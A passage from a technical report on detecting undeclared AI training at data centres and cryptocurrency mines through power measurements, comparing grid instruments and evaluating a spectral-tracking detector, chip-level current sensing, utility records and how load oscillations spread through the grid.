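On a 60 Hz grid, this extra factor is within 3% of 1 for any swing up to 20 Hz. The table gives some of their results for three window lengths.

| Swing | One mains cycle | Two cycles | Five cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 Hz | 100% | 99.99% | 99.95% |
| 2.5 Hz | 99.7% | 99% | 93% |
| 5 Hz | 99% | 95% | 74% |
| 7.4 Hz | 97% | 90% | 48% |

At f₀ / N, the swing disappears from the PMU's readings. With a five-cycle window on a 60 Hz grid, this happens at 12 Hz. Just above that frequency, the swing reappears upside down, so the PMU shows a peak when the real load is at its lowest. Ou and colleagues call this a phase flip.

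Ou and colleagues take a five-cycle window as typical for M-class devices, which would lose a quarter of a 5 Hz swing. Yet the commercial PMU in the laboratory tests preserved a 5 Hz swing with a six-cycle window, probably because it gives some samples in the window more weight than others, whereas the formula assumes equal weights. Their figures are therefore probably too pessimistic for some devices between about 3 and 8 Hz. The choice of window makes little difference when measuring training iterations, since even five equally weighted cycles keep about 99% of a 1 Hz swing.

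They also argue that a phasor cannot represent some waveforms at all, because the two sidebands of those waveforms differ in height. In an example with a 2.8 Hz oscillation, a phasor model fitted the waveform almost perfectly when the sidebands were equal, but the error was 2.5% when one was half as high as the other. The example probably overstates the problem for slow swings, because only the wave's height could vary in the model, while a real PMU also reports the wave's changing angle. Their circuit simulations used power inverters, not data centres.

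Both studies therefore support using PMUs for the iteration band. Chatterjee and colleagues put that band at about 0.1 to 1 Hz and the faster fluctuations within the computing phase at 5 Hz and above, where PMU readings become increasingly unreliable. *Monitoring Oscillations from Large Data Centers* (Jenkins, 2026), a summary for the US Department of Energy, says that PMUs can miss or misrepresent the high-frequency oscillations that AI causes. That is correct, but a detector for the iteration cycle does not need those frequencies.

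### Power-quality meters

Power-quality meters check whether a supply meets limits on voltage dips, harmonics and flicker. Utilities place them in substations and at large customers' connections, and some customers own them. The meters sample the waveform quickly but usually store summaries. Under the international standard, they use a basic window of about 0.2 seconds and combine the results into values for 3 seconds, 10 minutes and 2 hours.

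How well a meter shows fast power swings depends heavily on which values it stores. A 0.2-second average keeps 95% of a 0.9 Hz swing, while a 3-second average keeps less than 10% and is produced too infrequently to show the swing's true frequency. An inspector should therefore ask whether the owner can set the meter to save the 0.2-second power values.

Ou and colleagues suggest power-quality meters as a source of waveform data, but Chatterjee and colleagues write that many of these meters would need a significant redesign to measure oscillations in narrow frequency bands. Both can be right, since a meter may record the full waveform during a disturbance and keep only summaries the rest of the time.

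### Point-on-wave recorders

A point-on-wave recorder stores the voltage and current samples themselves. NASPI (2020) counts instruments as high-resolution if they take more than 256 samples a second, and the fastest take up to a million. Most recorders used on the grid take between several hundred and tens of thousands. Multiplying voltage by current at each instant and adding the three phases gives the power, without the PMU's filter. The transformers that scale down the voltage and current for the recorder also affect the signal, but Chatterjee expects their effect to be minor below 60 Hz.

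Utilities already have many of these instruments in the form of digital fault recorders, which sit in substations and save a short recording when something unusual happens. A training run may never trigger one, because its power swings are part of normal operation and can stay below the threshold for a disturbance. Chatterjee says setting a recorder to trigger on oscillations is possible but usually difficult. The inspector would need continuous recording, or at least recordings at times the site's owner could not predict.

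Recording continuously across a utility's network produces a lot of data. Chatterjee and colleagues cite a Dominion trial that took 16 samples per mains cycle at 66 substations and produced about 3.9 terabytes a day. Even over links of one gigabit a second, sending a day's data to central servers took several hours. They recommend analysing the waveforms on site and sending only summaries, such as the frequency, size and duration of each oscillation.

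Data from a single inspected site is much easier to handle. Recording three voltages and three currents at 960 samples a second, with four bytes per sample, produces about 2 gigabytes a day, or roughly 60 gigabytes a month. An ordinary hard drive could hold more than a year of data. Getting permission to install the recorder and making sure nobody tampers with it are harder than storing the data.

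The sampling rate should suit the signal being measured. A recorder taking 960 samples a second can capture the iteration cycle, the faster ripple and the 23 Hz oscillation, but not the 660 and 780 Hz harmonics of a smelter's rectifiers, which together require more than 1,560 samples a second.

### Which instrument shows which signal

The table assumes that each instrument measures the whole site's supply before any equipment that smooths the load.

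| Signal | Billing meter | SCADA | PMU | Power-quality meter | Continuous point-on-wave recorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine cuts or potline closures lasting hours | Clear | Clear | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| One-minute pause of 80 MW | Dip of 5.3 MW in a 15-minute average | Clear | Clear | Clear in 3-second values | Clear |
| Training iterations, about 0.1 to 1 Hz | Not visible | Mostly scattered readings or a false rhythm | Clear | Clear if it stores 0.2-second power values | Clear |
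| Ripple within the computing phase, about 5 to 30 Hz | Not visible | Scattered readings at best | Often weakened, sometimes at a false frequency | Partly, as flicker | Clear |
| Rectifier harmonics at 660 and 780 Hz | Not visible | Not visible | Filtered out | Clear | Clear above 1,560 samples a second |

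## Can software find a training run in a power trace?

An engineer could look for a training line by eye in the spectrum of a phasor record, but an inspectorate watching dozens of sites around the clock would need software. The detector that Kimpson and colleagues published in October uses five minutes of power readings to detect whether a site that has declared only inference is training instead.

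Looking for the tallest peak in a single five-minute spectrum is not enough, because a real run's cadence drifts. Each iteration ends only when the slowest chip finishes, so one overheating chip or congested network link slows the whole run. Measurements from production clusters, which Kimpson and colleagues cite, show such faults cutting speed by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. When the cadence changes during a recording, its peak in the spectrum spreads out and shrinks.

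### Following a line that moves

The detector cuts the five minutes into 36 overlapping 16-second pieces, each starting 8 seconds after the last, and calculates a spectrum for each. Sixteen seconds of readings can separate frequencies 0.0625 Hz apart, which gives 23 frequency steps between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. This band covers the 0.5 to 1.5 Hz cadences in Ko and Zhu's model.

The software then measures how far each frequency stands out from the rest of its piece. Let S(j, k) be the strength of the spectrum in piece j at frequency step k, and let M(j) be the median strength of that piece across the band. The contrast is

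L(j, k) = ln S(j, k) − ln M(j).

A contrast of 0 means the strength equals the piece's median, and a contrast of 2 means it is about 7.4 times the median. Because each piece is compared with its own median, a general rise in the site's fluctuations does not look like a line.

Finally, the software searches for the best path through the 36 spectra, choosing one frequency step kⱼ in each piece. The score is

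V = (1/36) × the largest possible value of [Σ L(j, kⱼ) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁|], with λ = 1.

A path's score is the sum of the contrasts at the frequencies it visits, minus one for every 0.0625 Hz it moves between neighbouring pieces. Suppose that in three successive pieces the contrast is 2.0, 0.5 and 0.3 at 0.8125 Hz, and 0.4, 1.9 and 2.2 at 0.875 Hz. Staying at the lower frequency scores 2.8, and staying at the higher one scores 4.5. Starting at the lower frequency and moving up after the first piece scores 2.0 + 1.9 + 2.2 − 1 = 5.1, so the best path follows the line as it moves.

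The software can find the best of about 10⁴⁹ possible paths without trying them all. For each frequency in each piece, it keeps only the best path that ends there, because a worse path to the same point can never lead to a better result. Engineers also use this method, called the Viterbi algorithm, to follow faint tones in sonar, and astronomers use it to search for gravitational waves.

The software can always find a path that scores above zero, even in random noise, so it raises an alarm only when the score, V, exceeds a threshold. Kimpson and colleagues used simulated honest sites to set this threshold at about 0.91. One simulated inference record scored 0.73, which is below the threshold.

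### How well it worked on simulated sites

Kimpson and colleagues tested the detector on simulated five-minute power traces, 200 of training and 200 of inference. In both groups, the main job took 90% of the site's peak power, and small training and fine-tuning jobs took the other 10%. The researchers simulated the training power with Ko and Zhu's model, adding a slow drift in cadence, and wrote their own model for inference.

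With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector found every training run whose cadence had a typical drift of 0.4 Hz or less. It found 99% at a drift of 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz. A simpler test for a peak at a fixed frequency found 98% of runs without drift, but only 59% at a drift of 0.1 Hz and 23% at 0.4 Hz.

For comparison, Kimpson and colleagues built a benchmark from the average spectra of the simulated training and inference sites, which an inspector would not have. It detected every training run, so training and inference are easy to separate in this simulation. The main doubt is whether real sites behave like the simulated ones. The inference model is the less certain part because nobody has checked it against measured traces. They deliberately made its fluctuations large, which should make the test harder than it would be with a real inference site.

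The 1% false-alarm rate is also imprecise, because it comes from only 200 inference traces, two of which scored above the threshold. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.1% and 3.6%.

Some training runs may fall outside the search band even if nobody is disguising them. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* gives a range of 1 to 10 seconds for an iteration. If iterations take longer than about 3.3 seconds, the run's main line is below 0.3 Hz, the lower limit of the band. The detector might still pick up a weaker line at two or three times that frequency. Inspectors could extend the band downwards, but they would need longer pieces of the trace to resolve the slower cycles.

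### The slowest meter that works

The detector needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. It worked almost perfectly with 2, 5, 10 or 20 readings a second, but found only 33% of training runs with one reading a second and did no better than chance with one every two seconds. At 20 readings a second, it found 94% of training runs when each reading was averaged over half a second, but only 32% when each was averaged over a full second, because a one-second average removes a 1 Hz cycle.

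Two readings a second are enough only because the simulated meter had no anti-aliasing filter. Without one, cadences between 1 and 1.5 Hz appear as false spectral lines between 0.5 and 1 Hz, and the detector finds those instead. A meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole band.

Of the instruments in the previous section, a phasor measurement unit and a power-quality meter that stores its 0.2-second power values both meet these requirements. Billing meters and SCADA are too slow. At a mine, sampling at the minimum rate would be risky, because an electrical oscillation like the one in Texas could produce a false line inside the search band. At 20 readings a second, that oscillation would appear near 3 Hz, outside that band.

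The wiring and power equipment between the chips and the meter must also not smooth out the cycle. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated equipment that removed at least 90% of the swing at 1.0 to 1.2 Hz, detection fell to between 45% and 63%.

### A regular schedule is not proof of training

The detector finds regular schedules, which loads other than training can also have. Kimpson and colleagues showed this with five simulated loads that were not training a model. One did all the work of a training iteration and then discarded the result. Another only calculated gradients. The others were a repeating program unrelated to AI, an oscillating power controller and inference requests that arrived at regular intervals. The researchers gave the software seven measurements of each trace in addition to the score V and tried three ways of combining them. All three misclassified at least 97% of the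 traces from each load as training.

If two loads draw power in exactly the same pattern, no software can separate them from power data alone, even with a better meter. Large batches of similar inference requests could also produce a pattern close to that of training.

Searches for gravitational waves pick up similar false signals, so astronomers keep a list of the spectral lines that their instruments produce. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that inspectors could keep such a list for each site, but they would need access to the site's equipment to compile it.

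Kimpson and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, power readings might not rule out hidden computing equal to 116% of the chips' declared capacity. Under the tightest restrictions they considered, the figure is 5.9%.

### What would probably change at a mine or a furnace

Kimpson and colleagues did not test the detector against bitcoin mines, smelters or furnaces, so the following is inference from the score formula and the load profiles in earlier sections.

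A mine whose readings contain only random noise should score about as low as inference and rarely raise an alarm. But the score measures contrast rather than megawatts, so even a tiny regular cycle stands out in a very steady load. In a 100 MW mine, for example, a regular cycle only 0.2 MW high, perhaps from fan or pump controls, should trigger an alarm if the meter has a random error of 0.5%, roughly the error in the simulations. By comparison, the 100 MW training job in the earlier example had a line 16.5 MW high. Requiring a minimum line height in megawatts would prevent most of these false alarms, but small training jobs would be missed.

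Curtailment could also cause a false alarm. The detector subtracts the average of the whole five minutes before it calculates the spectra. If a mine drops from 100 MW to 5 MW halfway through, every 16-second piece sits far above or below that average, and the offset leaks into the lowest frequencies of the band. An inspector would easily recognise the cause, and subtracting each piece's own average would remove most of the effect.

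Arc furnaces are a more serious problem. The simulated inference had a nearly flat spectrum across the search band, but much of a continuous furnace's fluctuation is below 1 Hz. If its spectrum falls as the inverse square of the frequency, the strength at 0.31 Hz is about ten times the strength at 1 Hz. A path that stayed at the bottom of the band would then score about 2, more than twice the threshold. The detector could therefore raise an alarm in nearly every five-minute record of a furnace that has no spectral line.

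Comparing each frequency with its close neighbours, instead of with the median of the whole band, should help. Kimpson and colleagues also suggest setting the threshold from a site's records for periods when it is known not to be training. At a steelworks, this would raise the threshold and make a small training job on the same meter easier to miss.

A smelter that sells frequency regulation may change its load in steps every four seconds. The steps could produce weak signals at 0.5, 0.75 and 1 Hz, which might be enough to trigger a false alarm if the load is otherwise steady. Particle accelerators would almost certainly trigger one. The 1.2-second cycle at CERN, for example, corresponds to 0.83 Hz, near the middle of the search band. Krajacic and colleagues list accelerators, furnaces and smelters among the large pulsing loads that caused grid oscillations decades before AI.

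### Evidence from real sites

No one appears to have published a test of a training detector on power measured at a mine, a furnace or a known training site. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) reviewed 160 documents on how data centres and other large computing loads behave on the grid. Among them, almost all the simulation studies of power swings caused by computing used synthetic load profiles or profiles derived from the computers' own activity records. Most measurements from whole sites belong to the site operators. Kimpson and colleagues plan a test with an outside meter and real training on many chips, but do not yet have the hardware.

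The year of phasor data from Dominion Energy's 100 MW data centre comes closest, although the site's workload is unknown. Mishra and colleagues found that each pattern of swings lasted at least several days. The spectral peaks moved continuously in December 2024 and stayed at fixed frequencies in 2025. This supports tracking a moving peak over a long period. However, the most common pattern, at 0.2 Hz, is below the detector's search band.

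Software has sorted real sites by their slower load patterns, with limited success. In *Non-Conforming Load Pattern Analysis*, Ghosh, Luthra and colleagues (2026) used hourly averages from 46 Dominion transformers over two summer days. Their program put each transformer in its own group, then repeatedly merged the two most similar groups until three remained. One group had a daily range four to five times as wide as the others and peaked with the temperature, so they judged that it mainly served homes and businesses. They attributed the other two to different kinds of data centre, but concluded that precise classification was not feasible because one transformer may supply several kinds of customer. The study included no known cryptocurrency mines.

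### Sensors close to the chip

Researchers do have real measurements from sensors on single chips. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200, a chip newer than the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings at ten million readings a second, covering 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. Always guessing the most common class would have been right 55% of the time.

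The clearest sign of training was the parameter update, when the current became quieter and its spectrum changed. Reducing the sampling rate to about 38,000 readings a second still left accuracy at 95%.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses a different approach, called a signature check. The software is trained only on recordings of the work an operator has declared, and it flags anything that does not resemble them. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200. The declared work was idling and the two stages of inference. The software scores a five-second window every second and raises an alarm when three of five successive windows do not resemble the declared work.

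On the test day, the check detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, the shortest of which lasted 5.1 seconds. The median delay was 3.0 seconds, excluding 47 episodes that began when the alarm was already on. The check raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip was idle for most of that time. It raised none during inference, but the test included only about half an hour of inference without training, so the true rate during inference could still be as high as six an hour.

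An alarm from the signature check indicates undeclared computing, which may not be AI training. The alarm was on 99.8% of the time when the chip ran other programs unrelated to AI. The check could suit a declared bitcoin mine, which should only ever do one kind of computing, so any other work would be a reason to visit the site.

The check depends on complete and honest reference recordings. When Kimpson left idling and one stage of inference out of the reference, the alarm stayed on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Other faults in the reference made the check miss every hidden episode without raising any alarm, so inspectors would have to watch the recordings being made and regularly test the check with known training. They would also need recordings from several days, because with a short reference from a single day, the check flagged 29% of the same inference work on other days.

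### Why these results do not carry over to a facility meter

The probe used in both chip-level studies blocks frequencies below 34 Hz, while the detector for whole sites uses frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, so success in one band is not evidence of success in the other.

Most of the fast detail also disappears before it reaches the facility meter. Cheerla notes that a server's power supply holds its input current for one or two mains cycles, even though the chip can change its power within microseconds. Small timing differences between chips remove more of the detail. With the 10-millisecond timing errors in the earlier example, the chips' combined power keeps about 10% of a 34 Hz swing and practically none of a 100 Hz swing.

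A single chip has no other chips to exchange gradients with, so its power barely dips between iterations. Those dips are the main feature that a facility meter would show. Kimpson and colleagues measured a swing of only about 0.4% on one busy A100, compared with a 30% dip in their whole-site simulation.

The chip-level studies also leave the mining question open, because none of the 25 non-AI tasks that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded was cryptocurrency mining.

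At a scale between these two, *Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020) identified programs running on a whole rack of scientific computers from one power sensor. Kimpson points out that such studies assume the operator is not trying to hide anything.

### Watching for a whole day

A 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute record is too high for continuous use. A day contains 288 such records, so an honest site would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the records into a single test.

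The test compares each record's score with 5,000 scores from simulated honest sites. Let p be the share of scores, including the new one, that are at least as high as the new one. The test converts p into a factor of 1 / (2√p), multiplies the factors together through the day, and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A record that scores higher than all 5,000 has a p of 1/5,001 and a factor of about 35, so two in a row are enough to raise the alarm. A mid-ranking record, with a p of 0.5, has a factor of 0.71 and lowers the product.

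If an honest site's records are independent of one another, the chance of a false alarm stays below 0.1% however long the inspectors watch. The test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of honest operation.

Inspectors would still have to decide how often to restart the test. On an average honest day, the product shrinks by a factor of about 10²⁴. If a site began training after 30 honest days, the test would need about 39 hours of top-scoring records to recover and raise an alarm. Restarting every morning avoids this delay but creates a new 0.1% risk of a false alarm at each site each day, or about 50 false alarms a year across 136 honest sites.

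Kimpson and colleagues also tested the detector against simulated attempts to disguise training. They tried eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings in total, and the detector still found at least 95% of five-minute records in 43 of those settings. The strongest disguise they found hid up to 73% of the records, but the day-long test caught 87% of those runs. In an experiment with a very small language model, this disguise required 93% more computing to reach the same result. The extra computing needed for a large model is unknown, and the simulations did not include energy storage that could flatten the load before it reaches the meter.

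Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises on a single chip. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69%, and the improved software still detected at least 98% of the recordings for each one.

### How often a flagged site would be the right one

Suppose inspectors run the detector once at each of 137 declared mines, the number that the EIA identified in the United States, and exactly one of them is secretly training. The detector flags that site with a probability of 0.96. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it also flags an average of 136 × 0.01 = 1.36 honest mines. The chance that a flagged site is the right one is therefore

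0.96 / (0.96 + 1.36) = 41%.

| False-alarm rate per site | Honest mines flagged, on average | Chance that a flagged site is the right one |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 4.9 | 16% |
| 1% | 1.36 | 41% |
| 0.1% | 0.14 | 88% |

The 3.6% row uses the upper end of the plausible range for the five-minute test. The last row resembles the day-long test, which should catch an undisguised run almost every time. With the strongest disguise, the detection rate falls to 87%, but 86% of flagged sites would still actually have a training run.

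These figures assume that mines set off false alarms as rarely as simulated inference does, and that the alarms happen by chance. But a regular cycle in a mine's electrical equipment would trigger the detector in record after record. If five of the 136 honest mines had such a cycle, the detector would probably flag all five, and only about one in six flagged sites would be hiding a training run. Watching for longer would not improve those odds, so inspectors would have to visit the flagged sites and trace each cycle to its source.

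## What do utilities and grid operators already see?

Inspectors could ask a flagged site's utility for information before they install a meter or visit. The owner of a 200 MW site has to apply for a grid connection, so the utility knows a good deal about the site before taking any readings. Grid planners need to know how large the load will be, how fast it can change and how its equipment reacts when the voltage dips. Once the site is running, the utility's recorders may also capture swings in its power use.

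### What an owner tells the utility

In May, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for most of the continent's grid, issued its highest level of alert about data centres and cryptocurrency mines. In *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), NERC urges grid planners to collect each site's expected minimum and maximum power, its power factor, the share of its power that goes to computing, and how fast it can ramp up and down. It also urges them to ask about protective equipment, on-site generation and what the site is used for, such as traditional computing, AI training, inference or cryptocurrency mining, with percentages if it has several uses.

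Certain changes at a site trigger new reliability studies. NERC wants these changes to include repurposing, such as turning a data warehouse or cryptocurrency mine into an AI training facility. If they did, an owner who repurposed a site in secret would have to mislead the utility as well as the inspector. Engineers could also notice the change. In *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026), a voluntary guideline, NERC warns that a site that switches from cloud services to training language models may break power-quality limits it used to meet.

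Utilities had to acknowledge the May alert and report on their progress by 3 August, but NERC cannot penalise them for failing to carry out the actions. Their answers to an earlier alert showed that they generally lacked adequate procedures for these loads. NERC is also working to register the owners of these loads directly. Its draft criteria cover sites of at least 20 MW that connect at 60 kilovolts and contain more than 1 MW of computing equipment.

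In Texas, ERCOT (2026) defines a large load as one or more facilities at a single site with a combined peak of at least 75 MW. It has a separate category for sites where at least half the demand is electronic, mainly computing. *Dynamic Model Submission and Review Requirements for Large Loads* (Kang, 2026) outlines a rule that would make owners submit a dynamic model of their site and test its quality. A dynamic model is a set of equations that predicts how a site's power responds to a disturbance. It describes power supplies and cooling, not the programs that the computers run, so the owners of a cryptocurrency mine and an AI site with similar electrical equipment could submit similar models.

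Forecasts may be more revealing. In its guideline, NERC recommends that large sites forecast their demand from five minutes to seven days ahead, and that grid operators compare the forecasts with what the sites actually draw. An AI company posing as a cryptocurrency miner would have to forecast cuts in its demand for times when electricity is expensive, and then make them. It could do this, but it would lose computing time with each cut.

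The reliability of a site's declared use depends on how well it is checked. Gravois (2025) reports that ERCOT worked with utilities to confirm the type of load at its approved large sites, which then totalled about 6,300 MW, mostly cryptocurrency mines and traditional data centres. But when ERCOT reviewed a series of sudden load losses, it said only that the sites that had come through its new approval process were cryptocurrency mines "to our knowledge".

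### Three recorded oscillations

Grid engineers have published measurements of three data-centre or mining oscillations in enough detail to compare them.

| Place and date | Frequency | Size | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion Energy's grid, June 2022 | 14.7 Hz | Enough for substation staff to notice flickering | Backup power units at a data centre |
| Texas cryptocurrency mine, autumn 2024 | 23 Hz | 50 MW | Almost certainly electrical equipment |
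| Dominion Energy's grid, July 2025 | 0.4 Hz | 10 to 15 MW | A data centre's own load cycle |

Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues (2025) analysed the first case. The oscillation started after four generators at a nearby hydroelectric plant shut down in the night, and lasted about two hours. It stopped shortly after a setting was changed on a device that steadies the voltage. The stored PMU data had only 30 reports a second, so oscillations at 14.7 Hz and 15.3 Hz would have looked the same. Six minutes of the waveform, saved by a fault recorder, confirmed that the frequency was 14.7 Hz.

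The data centre's owner later traced the problem to the input stage of its uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), which keep servers running when the mains fails. Mishra and colleagues found that a natural oscillation at 10 to 11 Hz had become unstable as grid conditions changed, then jumped to the higher frequency. They searched older records for similar events by comparing the strongest signal between 13 and 15 Hz with the median between 5 and 15 Hz. They found several more, some of which began and ended without any noticeable change on the grid.

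The same records contain a signal that could be mistaken for AI training. The voltage dipped exactly once a second, and the dips grew larger for about ten seconds of every minute. They produced spectral lines at 1 Hz and its multiples, where an inspector might expect to see those of a training run. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the larger dips could reflect a data centre's duty cycle, but they did not identify the source.

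An inspector should be suspicious of a load that oscillates at exactly 1 Hz for days. It is unlikely to be training, because training iterations vary in duration, which widens the spectral line.

Only the 0.4 Hz swing in the table came from a load cycle at a frequency typical of training, and that site's workload is unknown. Mishra and colleagues write that talking to customers about such patterns is valuable but too slow to do for every site.

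### Limits on how far a load may swing

In October 2025, Yazdanpanah (2025) of ERCOT reported that there was no industry standard for how large loads should perform when their power oscillates below the mains frequency. ERCOT has since proposed one, mainly to protect power plants. The shaft between a turbine and its generator can twist back and forth at certain natural frequencies, and a load whose power swings at one of them can make the twisting worse. Zhang and Rose (2026) warn in *Large Load Power Variation Requirement Consideration* that unrestricted swings could cause "catastrophic generator damage".

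By June, the proposal limited the variation in a site's power to 10 MW from peak to trough in any five seconds. *Large Computational Load (LCL) Power Variation Limit Discussion* (Zhang and Rose, 2026) specifies that engineers should calculate power from instantaneous voltage and current and include all variations between 0.1 and 55 Hz. That range covers most training cadences, the faster ripple within an iteration, and the 23 Hz oscillation at the Texas mine. The power swing in that oscillation was five times the proposed limit.

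The 100 MW training job in the earlier example, with its 30% dip, would swing by 30 MW and break the limit. Without smoothing, a job with that dip could draw at most about 33 MW and still comply. If its power fell by 79%, as an H100 server's can between full stress and idle, the maximum would be about 13 MW. A 200 MW training site would have to keep its swings within 5% of its load.

The limit protects generators, but a site that complied with it could still have a rhythm that a meter at its connection could detect. A regular 10 MW swing is hundreds of times larger than the typical 0.03 MW fluctuation calculated earlier for a 100 MW mine.

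Under NERC's guideline, local planners should set their own numerical limits on the size and frequency of power swings, based on which natural oscillations a site could excite. When one of those oscillations is poorly damped, grid operators could ask the site to postpone work that would strengthen it. NERC suggests that AI companies reduce their swings with software, power smoothing on the chips or energy storage in the racks. In California, utilities and the grid operator are drafting their own technical requirements, according to CAISO's *Large Load Technical Requirements Straw Proposal* (2026).

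Such limits give utilities a reason to install the meters an inspector would want. NERC recommends recorders that run continuously at a lower resolution and switch to a higher one when triggered. Zhang and Rose (2026), in *Large Computational Load (LCL) Power Variation Limit and Monitoring Requirement*, say that Texas may need PMUs that provide more than 30 samples a second and extra triggers on its fault recorders. Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues point out that PMU filter losses also matter when engineers use the readings to check compliance.

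Meter position also affects what utilities can detect. ESIG calls for high-resolution metering of whole facilities, not just of individual feeders, the lines that bring power to a site. In Dominion's 0.4 Hz case, the data centre normally split its demand about equally between two supply points, but in July 2025 one was temporarily carrying the other's load. A recorder on only the unloaded supply point would have shown no swing.

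### Who can see the records

Most of this information moves between companies that run the grid. Under the May alert, companies that own transmission lines should pass recorder data to planners, regional coordinators and NERC when those bodies need it to investigate disturbances. NERC protects confidential information and gives the US energy regulator an anonymised summary of utilities' responses. None of these arrangements gives access to inspectors working under an AI agreement.

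Grid operators also have incomplete access to information about large loads. ESIG's *Engaging with Large Loads* reports that large loads in Texas are not registered as market participants, so ERCOT has limited means to investigate what happened inside one and sends the owners requests for information. For monitoring, ERCOT has combined the large loads from its interim approval process into a single data channel. The combined total can show that Texas mines switched off on a hot afternoon, without identifying any that kept running.

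An agreement would therefore need its own provision for access. It could require utilities to give inspectors the connection file and the raw recordings for named sites, or let inspectors install their own recorder beside the utility's. The second option would cost more, but inspectors could check the two sets of readings against each other.

### How utilities find hidden mines

Utilities find undeclared cryptocurrency mines, usually because the miners are stealing electricity. The basic method is an energy balance, in which the utility measures the power leaving a local transformer, then subtracts the power recorded by customers' meters and the expected losses in the wires. Suppose a transformer supplies 900 kW, the meters add up to 620 kW and losses account for 27 kW. The missing 253 kW would run about 72 mining machines of 3.5 kW each, or any other equipment that draws as much.

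This can work on a large scale. Malaysia's energy ministry reported in 2025 that the national utility had lost more than $1 billion since 2020 to illegal cryptocurrency mining at nearly 14,000 premises. But an energy balance shows only that electricity is missing, and someone still has to inspect the site to find out where it went. In May 2021, police in the English West Midlands raided an industrial unit that they thought was a cannabis farm because of its heat, wiring and ventilation. They found about 100 mining machines running on stolen power.

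A utility can also look for customers who use more power than their premises would suggest, such as a small warehouse that draws the same high power all day and night. Hourly records might have helped in the West Midlands, since cannabis growers usually switch their lamps off for part of the day, while miners run their machines continuously.

Neither method helps much with a declared 200 MW mine. Its owner pays for the electricity, so none is unaccounted for, and the utility expects a high, flat load. These cases show that utilities can find unexpected consumption, but they don't show that utilities can tell one kind of computing from another.

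### How a swing spreads through the grid

An inspector who is refused access to a site's meter might try to detect the site's load pattern from elsewhere on the grid. When a load repeatedly rises and falls, generators across the grid slow down and speed up slightly in response, and the power flows between them change. This is called a forced oscillation because the load, rather than the grid's own dynamics, keeps driving it.

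A grid also has natural oscillations, in which groups of generators swing against one another, typically at 0.1 to 2 Hz. If a load's power draw swings at one of these frequencies, the grid's response builds up. For a single natural oscillation with damping ratio ζ, a load swing at the natural frequency produces a response about 1 / (2ζ) times as large as a very slow change of the same size would. This factor is about 17 with 3% damping and 5 with 10%.

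A training load can excite a grid's natural oscillation without repeating at exactly the same frequency, because the load also contains waves at multiples of its iteration frequency. The job described earlier swings by 30 MW and computes for two thirds of each cycle. If it repeats 0.2 times a second, its main wave has an amplitude of 16.5 MW, and a grid with a natural oscillation at 0.4 Hz and 3% damping amplifies that wave only 1.3 times. The job's wave at 0.4 Hz is half as large, but the grid amplifies it 17 times, so it causes about six times as much oscillation. Uneven iterations would reduce the effect by spreading the wave over nearby frequencies.

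Krajacic and colleagues used equations of this kind, checked against simulations of three test grids, to find where a data centre with swinging power demand would do the most harm. The harm depends on the damping, the frequency and the site's position in the network. In simulation, large enough swings could make oscillations grow without limit on an otherwise stable grid.

Two data centres can strengthen or weaken each other's effect. If their separate effects at some point on the grid have heights a and b and differ in timing by an angle φ, the combined height is

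√(a² + b² + 2ab cos φ).

Equal periodic effects from two sites add up to twice the effect of one site when they coincide, and cancel when they are half a cycle apart. If they differ by a third of a cycle, the total equals that of one site. An observer at a single distant point could therefore see a strong signal from two modest jobs, or almost none from two large ones.

Ko and Zhu simulated many data centres on simplified models of the western and northeastern North American grids. Oscillations could become stronger when the loads fluctuated at more similar rates, when individual sites were larger or when the sites were more spread out. Both studies assess danger to the grid and do not test whether a distant observer could recognise training.

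### What a distant sensor would record

Rough calculations suggest that a swing fades quickly with distance unless it excites a natural oscillation. Near the site, the change in voltage as a fraction of its normal value is about

(R × ΔP + X × ΔQ) / V²,

where V is the voltage, ΔP and ΔQ are the changes in real and reactive power, and R and X are the grid's resistance and reactance as seen from the site. Reactance is the opposition to alternating current that comes from magnetic fields, and on high-voltage lines it is often about ten times the resistance.

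Suppose a short circuit at the site's connection point would draw 5,000 megavolt-amperes, a measure of the grid's strength there. A 30 MW swing in real power would change the voltage by only 0.06%, while a 30 Mvar swing in reactive power would change it by 0.6%. Training mostly varies real power. The 14.7 Hz oscillation was mainly in reactive power, which helps explain why it was so visible in the voltage.

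The 30 MW swing would also shift the timing of the voltage wave, called its phase angle, by about a third of a degree. PMUs can measure such shifts, but Mishra and colleagues relied more on the size of the voltage because clock errors in the instruments make the angle measurements less accurate.

A 30 MW swing in load would be hard to detect from a neighbouring country by measuring mains frequency, even though the frequency is the same across a connected grid when averaged over many seconds. Suppose a 50 Hz grid has 300,000 megavolt-amperes of generators, each storing enough energy in its spinning parts to supply full power for four seconds. If all the generators sped up and slowed down together, a 30 MW swing at 1 Hz would change the frequency by only 0.00005 Hz in each direction. Ordinary imbalances between supply and demand change it by hundreds of times as much, although mostly more slowly.

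Measurements also show that the signal fades as it spreads through the grid. In July 2025, most of Dominion's 0.4 Hz oscillation travelled along a single line to a larger substation, where it divided among several transformers and lines. Mishra and colleagues found no sign of it in the output of the nearest power plant, which had a capacity of 700 MW.

### Tracing an oscillation to its source

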